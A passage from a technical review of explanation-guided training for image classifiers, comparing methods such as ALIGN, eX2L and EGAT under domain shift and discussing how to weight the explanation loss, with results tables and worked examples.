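To test domain shift, Hong and colleagues trained on one domain at a time and tested on each of the other three, which is harder than the usual procedure. On VLCS, ALIGN had the best accuracy in 8 of the 12 pairs of training and test domains and did worse than ordinary training in the other 4. The table averages each network's accuracy over its three test domains.

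| Training domain | Ordinary training | DRE | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 76.9% | 75.0% | 76.8% |
| LabelMe | 71.2% | 66.5% | 77.2% |
| Caltech101 | 44.2% | 46.2% | 46.6% |
| SUN09 | 65.9% | 69.3% | 63.0% |
| **VLCS average** | 64.6% | 64.2% | 65.9% |
| Location 38 | 13.3% | 21.2% | 23.6% |
| Location 43 | 40.0% | 43.7% | 35.3% |
| Location 46 | 41.1% | 34.6% | 39.5% |
| Location 100 | 30.2% | 31.2% | 28.8% |
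| **Terra Incognita average** | 31.1% | 32.7% | 31.8% |

ALIGN's average gain over ordinary training on VLCS is 1.3 points, and all of it comes from the network trained on LabelMe. Over the other nine pairs of training and test datasets, ALIGN is 0.2 points worse on average. It falls furthest behind when trained on SUN09 and tested on Caltech101, where ALIGN scored 65.8%, ordinary training 73.4% and DRE 83.2%.

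The Terra Incognita results appear only in the appendix of the longer version, and they are weaker. ALIGN had the best accuracy in 1 of the 12 pairs and did worse than ordinary training in 6. It had the best AUC in 6 pairs, but these results don't support the abstract's statement that ALIGN consistently outperforms the other methods out of distribution.

Training at a single camera location also removes the usual background shortcut, because every animal appears in front of the same scenery, although lighting or season might still indicate the species. The network may instead fail at a new location because it was never trained on different scenery. A mask that directs attention to the animal could help with that too, but only if the masker, which was trained at the same single location, can find the animal in the new scene.

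No experiment compares SAM, brightness and learned masks as guides under domain shift. The ablation uses DRE as a stand-in for ALIGN without a guide. Compared with DRE, ALIGN with learned masks had an average accuracy 1.7 points higher on VLCS and 0.9 points lower on Terra Incognita.

### When the classifier shapes its own guide

The masker gets information about the object only from the classifier's confidence. Suppose the classifier has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them. It gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 from the grass alone and 0.4 from the cow alone. A mask over the grass gives d = 0.5 and a first term of 0.25, while a mask over the cow gives d = −0.5 and a first term of 2.25. The masker will therefore mark the grass, and the explanation loss will train the classifier to rely on it even more.

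The first 200 steps can't prevent this, because a classifier trained without guidance can learn the shortcut first. The size term might help if the object is much smaller than the background, but it would equally favour a small shortcut, such as a photographer's tag.

The masker also learns from partly blacked-out images, which raise the same doubt as the images with pixels removed to measure faithfulness. In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) removed important pixels from images of digits and found that the drop in accuracy depended on whether they filled the gaps with the black background or the average pixel value.

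Ismail and colleagues' own training method, one of ALIGN's baselines, is an earlier case where the guide comes from the network being trained. It hides the pixels with the smallest input gradients and trains the network to give the same output as before. This makes the maps less noisy, but it reinforces whatever the network already uses. That is less of a problem for their goal, which was clearer maps at the same accuracy.

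### A guide from a confounder classifier

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, bring in outside information through labels for the confounder, their term for the shortcut feature. In Waterbirds, for example, each image has one label for the bird and another for the background. One classifier learns to predict the bird and a second learns to predict the background, and the loss penalises overlap between their Grad-CAM maps:

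total loss = bird loss + λ_c × background loss + λ_s × similarity(bird map, background map)

The method doesn't need hand-drawn regions, because the second classifier's map guides what the first should avoid. It treats the gradients inside Grad-CAM as constants, so it needs no second derivatives. An epoch still takes about twice as long as in ordinary training because the method uses two networks.

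The classifiers can use the same information even when their maps don't overlap. If water fills the background, one classifier could use the water on the left and the other the water on the right. The similarity term also updates both networks, so the background classifier can reduce the penalty by moving its own map while the bird classifier keeps using the water.

Medina and colleagues tested eX2L with several similarity measures. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs, for the two best-performing measures on the hard version of Spawrious. Spawrious is a set of AI-generated dog pictures in which the breeds appear against different backgrounds in the test than in training. GroupDRO, the main competitor, uses the same confounder labels to give more weight to groups with high error, without an attribution map.

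| Training | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA | Spawrious, easy | Spawrious, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 23.7% | 39.6% | 84.1% | 54.9% |
| GroupDRO | 63.8% | 86.0% | 84.1% | 90.3% | 54.4% |
| eX2L, absolute difference | 67.6% | 87.5% | 82.6% | 88.1% | 66.3% |
| eX2L, cosine similarity | 66.2% | 85.7% | 84.1% | 87.7% | 64.3% |

The large gains over ordinary training depend heavily on how eX2L selects its training images. It draws equally from every combination of label and confounder, so that birds on mismatched backgrounds are no longer rare. The penalty alone didn't remove the shortcut. Without the balancing, the score on the worst group of the Waterbirds validation images fell from 86% to 18% for the version with cosine similarity, and from 86% to 53% for the version with absolute difference.

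Medina and colleagues didn't test balanced sampling without the penalty, so the closest comparison is GroupDRO, which also samples the groups equally. The best version of eX2L scored 1.5 points higher than GroupDRO on Waterbirds, the same on CelebA, and 2.3 points lower on the easy version of Spawrious.

The best evidence for the penalty comes from Hard Spawrious, where eX2L beat GroupDRO by 11.9 points. But eX2L's score there has a standard deviation of 8.7 points over three runs, and three of the five similarity measures did worse than ordinary training. With a larger network, ConvNeXt-Base, the lead shrank to 2.8 points.

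On CelebA, the task is to recognise hair colour and the confounder is gender. Both classifiers need some of the same pixels around the head, so a strict penalty on overlap can discourage the use of genuine evidence. Medina and colleagues suggest that this is why cosine similarity, which tolerates partial overlap, did better there than absolute difference.

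## Adding noise to the guide map in adversarial training

Chen and colleagues use a greyscale copy of the image as the guide, which is even easier to obtain than a learned mask. Their method, explanation-guided adversarial training (EGAT), combines this guide with a defence against deliberately altered images. They also added noise to the guide, replaced it with human annotations, and measured accuracy on unfamiliar collections of photographs. Few other experiments directly test how the quality of a guide affects accuracy under domain shift.

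### Training on worst-case inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to notice. In adversarial training, the developer generates such examples throughout training and teaches the model to classify them correctly:

minimise, over the model's weights, max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of prediction loss(x + δ, y)

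Developers usually approximate the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back any change larger than ε, and repeats. Chen and colleagues' standard attack uses 10 steps and ε = 0.02, which is about 5 of 255 brightness levels.

Adversarial training can leave a shortcut in place. In the two-feature example, suppose all variables are normally distributed and an attacker can shift x₁ and x₂ by up to ε each. The worst shift increases the size of the error by ε(|w₁| + |w₂|). This penalty depends only on the sum of the two weights, so it doesn't change the best way to divide that sum. Both weights shrink, but the model still puts four times as much weight on the shortcut as on the core feature.

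If the attacker can shift only x₂, by up to 1, the best weights are w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0. The model then ignores the shortcut because the developer knew which input to attack.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) uses masks in this way, attacking only the pixels marked as irrelevant, so the loss needs no attribution map. It illustrates the weakness of a purely local gradient penalty with a two-dimensional example in which the network's decision boundary is almost parallel to the shortcut's axis at each training point but curves in between.

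The table gives accuracy on the worst group, averaged over three runs. The digit images come from a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which the decoy fills half of each image.

| Training | Digits | Sugar beet leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Attack on marked pixels | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Both | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

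The attack did better than the gradient penalty on all three datasets, and combining them helped most on the digits. Heo and colleagues explain that the worst change is hard to find when much of the image is irrelevant. Random noise is even less effective there, because it averages out over many decoy pixels that all carry the same information.

### EGAT's loss and its greyscale guide

EGAT attacks the whole image and uses the guide only for the attribution map. Its loss has four parts:

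total loss = prediction loss + λ₁ × adversarial loss + λ₂ × explanation loss + regularisation loss

The adversarial loss is the prediction loss on attacked images, with weight λ₁ = 0.5. The explanation loss compares the Grad-CAM map with the greyscale image, with weight λ₂ = 1. The regularisation loss is the mixing loss from DRE, which ALIGN also uses. Two other weights, 1 and 0.2, scale the remaining parts. All four weights stay fixed during training.

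Chen and colleagues also want the map to stay stable when an attacker alters the image. Adversarial training may provide much of this stability without an extra loss term. In *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary adversarial training protected Grad-CAM maps better than defences designed to protect them, though every defence they tested lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 5 to 22 points.

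Chen and colleagues chose greyscale because it shows the outlines of objects, but the guide's values measure brightness, not contrast. A white wall can therefore score higher than the black cat in front of it. Inverting a photograph, so that black becomes white, keeps every outline but reverses the guide. If a red bird and the green leaves around it are equally bright, the guide doesn't distinguish them.

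Hong and colleagues' results with brightness as a guide also give little reason to expect a gain. On average over their eight datasets, using this guide lost 0.4 points compared with using no guide.

### The bound on changes of background

Chen and colleagues' main theoretical argument is Lemma 1, the bound introduced earlier for a background that changes by Δ. The lemma assumes that the object and background are cleanly separated, that the label depends only on the object, and that the model's gradient changes at a rate of at most κ.

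To derive the bound, start at the original image, where the gradient on the background has size g, and move in a straight line to the image with the new background. After a fraction t of the way, the gradient on the background is at most g + κtΔ. Adding up its effect along the whole path gives

change in prediction ≤ ∫₀¹ (g + κtΔ) × Δ dt = g × Δ + (κ/2) × Δ²

The second term matters because a new background is a much larger change than an adversarial attack. If each background value changes by 0.3 instead of 0.02, Δ is 15 times as large. The first term then grows by a factor of 15 and the second by a factor of 225.

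Ghitu and colleagues measured something close to κ on skin photographs with a coloured decoy patch, an upper limit on how much the gradient in the marked area could vary when the marked pixels changed slightly. The limit was about 6,700 after ordinary training and 5,800 with the penalty of Ross and colleagues. The version of their own method that directly lowers such a limit reduced it to 1.3. Accuracy on the worst group was 48%, 68% and 78%, respectively. The second term can therefore be very large even when the gradient at the training images is small, although limits of this kind are loose and may greatly exceed the true variation.

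The lemma and the method also use different attribution maps. The theory treats the map as the input gradient, but EGAT trains on Grad-CAM, which discards negative evidence. Suppose water in the background lowers a network's score for "landbird". The Grad-CAM map for "landbird" can be zero over the water, even though removing the water changes the prediction. A low explanation loss therefore doesn't guarantee a small g.

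The greyscale guide widens the gap because it encourages attribution on any bright background, while the lemma supports making the model insensitive to the background. Only a guide with low values on the background would push the network towards that insensitivity.

Chen and colleagues conclude that EGAT models provably change their predictions less under domain shift than models with standard adversarial training. The lemma doesn't prove this, because it applies to any sufficiently smooth model and doesn't show that EGAT training makes g or κ smaller.

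Their other theorem bounds the error under attack, but the guide map doesn't appear in it, so the bound is the same for an accurate guide and a useless one. The proof also assumes that the classification error changes smoothly with the input, but it jumps from 0 to 1 wherever the predicted class changes.

### What guidance adds on familiar images

Chen and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on each domain of VLCS and Terra Incognita, then removed parts of the loss to see what each contributed. The table averages their results on test images from the training domain, excluding Caltech101, where ordinary training already reaches 98.7%. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency scores indicate a more faithful map.

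| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 9.5% | 37.2 | 23.2 |
| EGAT without adversarial loss | 84.9% | 17.4% | 41.3 | 19.8 |
| EGAT without guidance | 82.4% | 52.5% | 42.3 | 28.8 |
| Full EGAT | 83.7% | 50.5% | 46.6 | 39.0 |

Nearly all the robustness to attacks comes from the adversarial loss. Adding guidance to it raised accuracy on unaltered images by 1.3 points and lowered accuracy under attack by 2.0. The effect on the maps was mixed. Removing the highlighted parts hurt the prediction more than before, as expected if the maps were more faithful, but the highlighted parts alone supported the prediction less well. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network may sometimes rely on less distinctive parts of the object, such as a cat's paws instead of its face.

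The network trained with guidance but no adversarial loss had the highest average accuracy on unaltered images. It also beat full EGAT on six of the seven domains. Given these results, a developer who isn't worried about attacks would have little reason to choose full EGAT.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar collections

Chen and colleagues also trained on one VLCS collection at a time and tested on the other three. Across the 12 train-test pairs, EGAT averaged 65.9%, compared with 61.5% for ordinary training. Input gradient regularisation (IGR), which penalises all input gradients alike and uses no guide, averaged 63.6%.

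The paper compares the methods mainly by rank. EGAT's average rank was 2.2 out of six methods, ahead of SGDrop at 2.8 and DRE at 3.5. SGDrop hides the most important features during training so that a network doesn't depend on too few of them. But the results for both SGDrop and DRE appear to contain a copying error. DRE scored 34.75% when trained on Caltech101 and tested on SUN09, and the same in the opposite direction. Scores for two more of DRE's dataset pairs and three of SGDrop's also match to two decimal places in both directions, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

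Hong and colleagues, from the same research group, tested DRE and SGDrop with a smaller network. When trained on SUN09 and tested on Caltech101, DRE scored 83.2% and SGDrop 65.1%, against 34.8% and 40.9% in the EGAT paper. EGAT ranks first on that pair of datasets with 74.2%, but it would probably have ranked below DRE if DRE's true score was close to 83.2%. The comparisons with ordinary training and IGR don't have this problem.

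### Noisy guides and human guides

To test the quality of the guide, Chen and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.5 to every value in the greyscale image. They also tried human guides. In other tests, they kept the greyscale guide but replaced Grad-CAM with other attribution methods, including SmoothGrad, which averages the input gradients of several noisy copies of an image, and Finer-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that identifies what distinguishes similar classes.

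These models must have been trained on Caltech101, although the paper's caption gives VOC2007 as the training set. The figures for EGAT, IGR and SGDrop are identical to those for training on Caltech101 in the main results. The other three datasets must therefore be the ones not used in training.

| Training | LabelMe | SUN09 | VOC2007 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.11% | 34.66% | 48.01% | 36.9% |
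| IGR, no guide | 33.01% | 43.04% | 52.96% | 43.0% |
| EGAT, greyscale guide | 38.15% | 39.04% | 46.59% | 41.3% |
| EGAT, mild noise | 38.02% | 38.58% | 46.55% | 41.1% |
| EGAT, heavy noise | 36.86% | 37.42% | 40.96% | 38.4% |
| EGAT, human guide | 40.19% | 45.44% | 56.80% | 47.5% |
| EGAT, greyscale guide, SmoothGrad | 40.51% | 44.50% | 50.20% | 45.1% |
| EGAT, greyscale guide, integrated gradients | 35.79% | 42.44% | 50.94% | 43.1% |
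| EGAT, greyscale guide, Finer-CAM | 38.49% | 44.44% | 45.16% | 42.7% |

Human guides raised average accuracy by 6.2 points over greyscale, and by 10.2 points on VOC2007. Both guides were used with the same loss and loss weights, so this is good evidence that the content of the guide matters for domain shift. A comparison with ordinary training would be weaker evidence, because ordinary training also lacks the adversarial and mixing losses. The table doesn't include the spread between runs, but human guides beat greyscale on all three collections.

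Every version of EGAT scored between 99.3% and 99.8% on Caltech101 test images, so a developer with only those photographs could hardly have noticed the difference between them.

It is much less clear whether the greyscale guide itself helps. IGR uses no guide and had a higher average than EGAT with greyscale, though EGAT did better on LabelMe. The most useful comparison would be EGAT with the explanation loss switched off, but Chen and colleagues tested that version only on images from the training domain. On unfamiliar collections, greyscale could therefore be slightly better or slightly worse than no guide. They also didn't try a guide made entirely of random numbers.

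Mild noise had little effect, which is unsurprising because it changes a typical pixel by only 2 or 3 of 255 brightness levels. Heavy noise lowered performance by 2.9 points on average, with most of the loss on VOC2007.

Even heavy noise has a fairly small effect on a coarse map. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of this network has 7 × 7 cells, so each cell of the Grad-CAM map covers 1,024 pixels. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, averaging it over a cell reduces its standard deviation from 0.5 to about 0.016, and the white wall would still be brighter than the black cat. Real guides are more likely to have systematic errors that don't average out, such as marking the sky in every picture of a bird.

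The attribution method also limited the benefit. With the same greyscale guide, SmoothGrad raised average accuracy by 3.8 points over Grad-CAM, more than half the gain from human guides. Chen and colleagues attribute such improvements to less noisy maps. SmoothGrad is also closer than Grad-CAM to the input gradient in their theory, and it isn't limited to Grad-CAM's 49 cells. They didn't test SmoothGrad with human guides, so we don't know whether the two gains would add up.

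The results for integrated gradients are harder to interpret because, with a black baseline, bright pixels tend to get larger attributions anyway. The map could therefore resemble the greyscale guide even if training barely changed what the network uses.

Ghitu and colleagues found less benefit from smoothing. When they replaced the plain gradient in Ross and colleagues' penalty with SmoothGrad, worst-group accuracy went from 85.4% to 85.3% on Decoy MNIST, from 63.0% to 64.6% on skin lesions and from 64.8% to 61.9% on sugar beet leaves. All three changes are well within the spread between runs. So a smoother map doesn't reliably improve guidance, and the gain in EGAT may depend on the guide or on how coarse the original map was.

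### Masks that are too large or in the wrong place

Ghitu and colleagues also tested systematic errors in the masks their own method uses to mark what the network should ignore. On digits and skin photographs with planted decoys, they enlarged the masks, shrank them, shifted them slightly or moved them far from the decoy.

Enlarging the masks did the most harm, because it trained the network to ignore useful features as well as the decoy. Shifted and misplaced masks also lowered accuracy, particularly on the skin photographs, where the masks were large. Shrinking the masks had little effect, as with the incomplete digit masks described earlier.

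The number of masks mattered less than their accuracy. On Decoy MNIST, the strongest version of the method kept its worst-group accuracy as fewer training images had masks, until none did. Ghitu and colleagues therefore advise developers to focus on making masks accurate rather than making more of them. Chen and colleagues' results with human guides also support this advice, though they add that even a good guide can be too restrictive when a class's causal features differ between domains.

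## Why a fixed weight can over-constrain a model under domain shift

Chen and colleagues keep the weight on EGAT's explanation loss at 1 for every image throughout training. Most guided methods also use a single weight, λ, which the developer has to choose before knowing where the model will be used. The data available for that choice usually contain the shortcut, and a penalty strong enough to remove the shortcut may also stop the model from using evidence it will need in a new domain.

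### Choosing λ when the validation data contain the shortcut

As the two-feature example showed, a developer who tuned λ on validation data that share the shortcut would set it to zero. Ross and colleagues instead choose λ so that the prediction loss and the weighted explanation loss are similar in size, to push training away from solutions that fit the labels but violate the mask. In their test, accuracy was highest when the two losses started out at a similar size, and a mismatch of a factor of ten made little difference. When λ was far too large, the network did no better than random guessing.

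The rule is only a rough guide to the scale of λ. In the two-feature example, the unguided model has a prediction loss of 0.17 and an explanation loss of 0.44 (the square of the shortcut's weight), so multiplying the explanation loss by λ = 0.375 makes the two terms equal. Training with that λ gives an error of 0.85 once the shortcut fails, but a λ ten times as large gives 0.52.

The attribution maps don't show where to stop increasing λ either. When Dembinsky and colleagues checked the rule, their explanation loss ranged from about the size of the prediction loss to a hundredth of that size. Even so, small values of λ shifted the maps, and larger values changed them little more.

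Viviano and colleagues chose λ on images in which the shortcut was already reversed. This is more informative, but it tunes the model for that one change.

### When the core feature fails instead

In the two-feature example, the mask penalises the shortcut x₂, and so far only x₂ has stopped tracking the label y. Suppose that the core feature x₁ fails instead. It keeps its variance of 2 but becomes independent of y and x₂, while x₂ works as before. The expected squared error is then

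(1 − w₂)² + 0.25w₂² + 2w₁²

| λ on x₂ | w₁ | w₂ | Error if the shortcut fails | Error if the core feature fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1.28 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.36 |

The strongest penalty is the best choice in one case, but in the other it does worse than a model that always predicts zero, which would score 1.00.

For every λ in this example, w₁ = (1 − w₂)/2, so the two errors simplify to

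shortcut fails: 0.5 + 1.75w₂²

core feature fails: 1.5(1 − w₂)² + 0.25w₂²

As the penalty shrinks w₂, the first error falls and the second rises. They are equal at w₂ = 1/3, where λ = 0.75 and both errors are 0.69. No fixed λ gives a lower worst-case error, but 0.69 is well above the 0.50 and 0.28 that a developer could get if they knew which feature would fail.

Knowing how likely each failure is would also help. If the two are equally likely, a λ of about 0.42 gives the lowest average error. If the shortcut is the one that fails in nine cases out of ten, the best λ is about 5, and if it is the one that fails in fewer than two cases out of nine, the best λ is zero. The training data contain no information about these odds.

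A fixed weight could cause a similar problem with animal pictures from different camera sites. Suppose raccoons walk towards the camera at one site, so annotators mark their faces. At a second site, the camera mostly catches them from behind, and the clearest evidence is the ringed tail. An ordinary network trained at the first site might learn to recognise the tail from the few pictures that show it. A strong penalty on using anything outside the marked faces discourages this, so the network has little evidence to use at the second site. A mask over the whole animal would let the network use the tail, but it wouldn't help with a night picture in which the animal is a blur and its surroundings are the best remaining clue.

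The choice of λ matters much less when the guide and the labels favour the same solution. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023) trained a small network with a constraint that the true function satisfied exactly, and found no significant trend in its error as λ changed.

When the training data contains a shortcut, the two losses conflict. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues that their gradients may then point in different directions and lead the model to a bad local optimum. The two-feature model has no bad local optima, but the conflict still results in a compromise. At λ = 1, training stops at w₂ = 0.29, where the prediction loss pushes w₂ up as hard as the penalty pushes it down. That value isn't ideal for either kind of failure.

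### Lowering the weight when the model is uncertain

Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why EGAT sometimes did worse than other methods on unfamiliar collections. One is noisy attribution maps, which they investigated by changing the attribution method and the guide. The other is that a class's causal features may differ between domains. Training for a stable attribution pattern can then tie the model to features that don't transfer.

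They did not test the second explanation, that a fixed weight over-constrains the model. It could account for some results, such as those for networks trained on VOC2007 and tested on SUN09, where EGAT scored 74.7% and IGR, which uses no guide, scored 79.8%. But a poor guide could explain these results equally well, since human guides did better than greyscale ones at the same weight.

One proposed remedy for over-constraint is to lower the weight of the explanation loss, λ, when the model is very uncertain about perturbed inputs. The proposal includes no formula or experiment. A simple version would multiply λ by 1 − H, where H is the entropy of the prediction, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means that all classes are equally likely. With two classes, a prediction made with 99% confidence would keep 92% of the weight, and one made with 60% confidence would keep 3%.

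*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) gives some support for the premise. On four tabular datasets, it found that explanations were less stable and less faithful where epistemic uncertainty was high, which is uncertainty from a model's lack of knowledge and not from noise in the data. Comparing an unreliable attribution map with a guide may achieve little. But the paper was about explaining finished models, and an unreliable map doesn't mean that the guide is wrong.

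A model's predictions could have the same entropy on two images that need different guidance weights. Suppose most cows in the training images stand on grass. A cow on a beach makes the model uncertain because the animal and the background point to different answers. Lowering the weight when entropy is high would then remove most of the guidance from an image where a mask over the cow would be especially useful. If a fence hides the cow and only the field is visible, the model is uncertain because the marked evidence is missing, and a lower weight is appropriate.

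A model that relies on grass to recognise cows is confident on ordinary pictures of cows on grass, so nearly the full penalty still applies there. This helps remove the shortcut, since most of the training images are of this kind. On the beach picture, the prediction loss also helps correct the model, because it is large when the model is unsure of the right answer. Losing the guidance there may therefore do less harm than it first appears. But the full penalty also remains wherever the guide is too narrow and the model is confident, as when a network correctly recognises a raccoon by its tail.

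The penalty of Ross and colleagues already behaves much like this. It acts on the gradient of the summed log probabilities. With K classes, probabilities pⱼ and class scores zⱼ (the network's outputs before conversion into probabilities), that gradient is

∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log pₖ = Σⱼ (1 − K × pⱼ) × ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ

When every class has probability 1/K, the penalty is zero even if the scores depend strongly on the input. With two classes, the squared penalty contains the factor (1 − 2p)², which is 0.96 at 99% confidence and 0.04 at 60%. The penalty still stopped the model from relying on the decoys in the paper's experiments, but those decoys matched the label in every training image. The experiments therefore don't show what happens when the decoy and label disagree in some training images.

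An adaptive weight also affects only training, so it can't respond to the domain in which the model is later used. Chen and colleagues would have to use perturbed training images in place of images from that domain, and the perturbations are tiny compared with a move to another camera site. In a linear model, the attribution map is the same for every input, so lowering the weight on some examples only lowers the average λ. A deep network has more to gain from adapting the weight to each example because it can use the background in some images and ignore it in others.

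### Applying the constraint at intervals

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, tested a constraint that does depend on the model's confidence. Their attribution method divides an image into 50 regions and looks for a small set S that supports the prediction. With p for the probability of the correct class, it scores a set by

F(S) = p(S alone) + 1 − p(everything except S)

The search adds one region at a time. It stops after ten regions, or once the chosen regions alone give a confidence above 80%.

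If the first region the search picks lies outside the object mask, the deviation loss equals that region's score. Each later region outside the mask adds a redundancy loss equal to the amount by which it raises the score. Suppose a patch of water alone gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.8, while the rest of the image gives 0.6. If the search picks the water first, the deviation loss is 0.8 + (1 − 0.6) = 1.2. If it picks part of the bird first and the water then raises the score from 1.2 to 1.3, the redundancy loss for the water is only 0.1.

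Training applies these losses, each with a weight of 0.5, only at every tenth step and only to images that the network classifies correctly with more than 75% confidence. These limits are meant to save computation and avoid over-constraining the model. The losses still penalize a network that confidently relies on the water. The confidence threshold is close to the EGAT proposal, but with a sharp cut-off. It may also introduce guidance gradually, since networks tend to be less confident early in training.

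Chen, Sun and colleagues trained a transformer on ImageNet-S, a set of photographs with outlined objects, and varied how often they applied the deviation loss and how much weight they gave it. Applying the constraint more often could raise accuracy, but applying it too often lowered accuracy. Accuracy was steady for small and moderate weights and clearly dropped for large ones. So a constraint can be too strong even when the test images come from the same source as the training images.

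The study did not vary the confidence threshold, the part most relevant to the EGAT proposal. The benefit of the interval is also hard to separate from the benefit of weaker guidance overall. A weight of 0.5 applied every tenth step averages 0.05 per step, and a fixed weight of 0.05 at every step might work equally well.

The main results cover three networks on two datasets. CLIP is pretrained on images with captions, ViT is a transformer, and ResNet is convolutional. Random background removal is a control that uses the same masks to blank out the background of some training images and adds no explanation loss. The table gives accuracy averaged over three runs.

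| Training | Saliency-Bench: CLIP | ViT | ResNet | ImageNet-S: CLIP | ViT | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.6% | 53.8% | 41.2% | 79.1% | 79.1% | 70.3% |
| Gradient penalty (Ross and colleagues) | 62.5% | 53.6% | 55.7% | 79.6% | 79.2% | 71.0% |
| Penalty on a Grad-CAM-type map | 61.7% | 52.0% | 55.4% | 79.1% | 70.1% | 72.7% |
| Random background removal | 64.4% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 80.1% | 76.9% | 70.8% |
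| Deviation and redundancy losses | 65.4% | 58.1% | 55.9% | 79.8% | 79.4% | 73.1% |

The new losses beat ordinary training in all six comparisons. They beat background removal in four, and their average lead over it across all six was one point, so much of the gain over ordinary training probably came from having the masks. With ViT on ImageNet-S, the penalty on a Grad-CAM-type map lowered the score by 9 points, which looks like over-constraint. The gradient penalty did not cause a similar drop there, so the type of map and loss may matter as much as when the constraint applies.

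Chen, Sun and colleagues say that their findings don't establish robustness to domain shift, though they tested two of the networks on noisy images in a single run. The noise lowered ResNet's accuracy by 28.5 points after ordinary training and by 10.2 points after training with the new losses. CLIP's accuracy fell more with the new losses, by 3.9 points compared with 0.8 after ordinary training.

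They also trained an AI agent to tap the right place on a phone screen. Its success rate rose from 84.6% to 89.2%, again in a single run. All the success rates they report are multiples of 1/65, so the improvement may be just three more correct taps.

### Weights based on the guide or on the losses

A developer could also give less weight to examples with unreliable guides. Faruqui and Dubey do a simple version of this by applying their explanation loss only when a disease is present and a radiologist has drawn at least one box for it, so the model isn't penalized when there is no guide.

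*ROGLE* (2026) goes further, although it has no explanation loss. It trains a model to find photographs of a person from a written description, using image-text pairs that sometimes don't match. It fits two bell curves to the losses, one for reliable pairs and one for unreliable ones, separately for long and short captions. Pairs that both fits classify as reliable get a weight of 2, pairs that both classify as unreliable get 0, and the rest get 1.

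Using the same procedure for an explanation loss would be risky. A network that recognises cows by the grass has a high explanation loss even when the mask over the cow is perfect. The procedure could treat that mask as unreliable and drop it, leaving the network to keep relying on the grass. Agreement between annotators would be a safer measure of reliability because it doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

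Learned loss balancing lets training set the weights itself. Kendall and colleagues proposed it in 2018 for models that learn several tasks at once. In a common version, each loss L has its own adjustable number s, and the total is

Σ ( e⁻ˢ × L + s )

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives e⁻ˢ = 1/L, so each loss has weight 1/L and every weighted loss equals 1. This in effect applies the rule of Ross and colleagues throughout training.

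*Adaptive Self-Supervised Surface-Related Multiple Suppression* (2026) applies the method to seismic data and describes as an advantage that it automatically gives less weight to a loss that grows out of proportion. With an explanation loss, this would make the penalty weak while the model relies heavily on the shortcut and increasingly strong as that reliance fades.

In the two-feature example, the explanation loss is w₂², so its weight, 1/w₂², grows without limit as w₂ shrinks, and training would drive w₂ to zero. *Residual SODAP* (2026), which uses the method for models that learn new domains one after another, keeps each weight between about 0.0025 and 20. With those limits, the two-feature model ends up with an effective λ of about 9. Its error is 0.50 if the shortcut fails and 1.35 if the core feature fails, almost the same as with a fixed λ of 10. Learned balancing saves the developer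 from choosing λ, but it can over-constrain the model just as much.

### Changing the weight over time

A simpler option is to change the weight on a schedule, as Hong and colleagues do with ALIGN's warm-up. *Learning To Focus* (2026) trains medical image classifiers on the prediction loss alone for a set number of epochs, then gradually raises λ to a maximum. Both schedules eventually apply the full penalty to every image, so neither helps when the guide is wrong for some images. A warm-up also gives the network time to learn the shortcut before guidance begins. It would not change the final result in the two-feature example, because the total loss has a single minimum that training reaches from any starting point.

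*TextTeacher* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive weights more directly, though its guidance comes from text, not attribution maps. Its experiments used a small image transformer trained on ImageNet with guidance weights from 0 to 0.8, with and without an adaptive factor. Without the factor, guidance helped at small weights but became brittle as the weight grew. The factor raised accuracy and kept training stable up to a weight of 0.6, with the best result at 0.5.

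The same experiments give a reason to doubt long warm-ups. Schedules that kept the guidance strong early in training did best, while one that reduced it quickly did worse. Switching the guidance off after epoch 30 or later did not change how quickly the network's features approached their final form, which suggests that the early epochs mattered most.

These results concern accuracy on ImageNet, not on a new domain. For explanation losses, Faruqui and Dubey wrote in May 2026 that little is known about "how explanation strength should be weighted during training". They tested four fixed weights on chest X-rays and found that the choice mainly affected a trade-off between how much of the marked area the maps covered and how precisely they stayed within it.

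A direct test of the EGAT proposal would compare models trained with the same explanation loss, using either a fixed or an adaptive weight, under two kinds of domain shift: one that breaks the shortcut and one that changes or hides the marked features. None of these studies made that comparison.

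## Whether the map changes or the behaviour changes

Choosing the right λ helps only if a lower explanation loss changes what the model uses, and it may not. Guided attention made the text classifiers' attention match the rationales, but the classifiers still relied on mostly the same words. Dembinsky and colleagues checked for the same problem in image classifiers. They built a dataset in which they controlled the shortcut's location and how well it predicted the label, then measured changes in the maps and in behaviour separately.

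### Clothing on photographic backgrounds

Each image shows a greyscale item of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset pasted onto a small colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The network has to identify which of ten classes the clothing belongs to. A program resizes and rotates each item, places it at random and records its outline, so the guide map is exact.

The dataset comes in versions with different shortcuts:

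- patch: a coloured square in the top left corner
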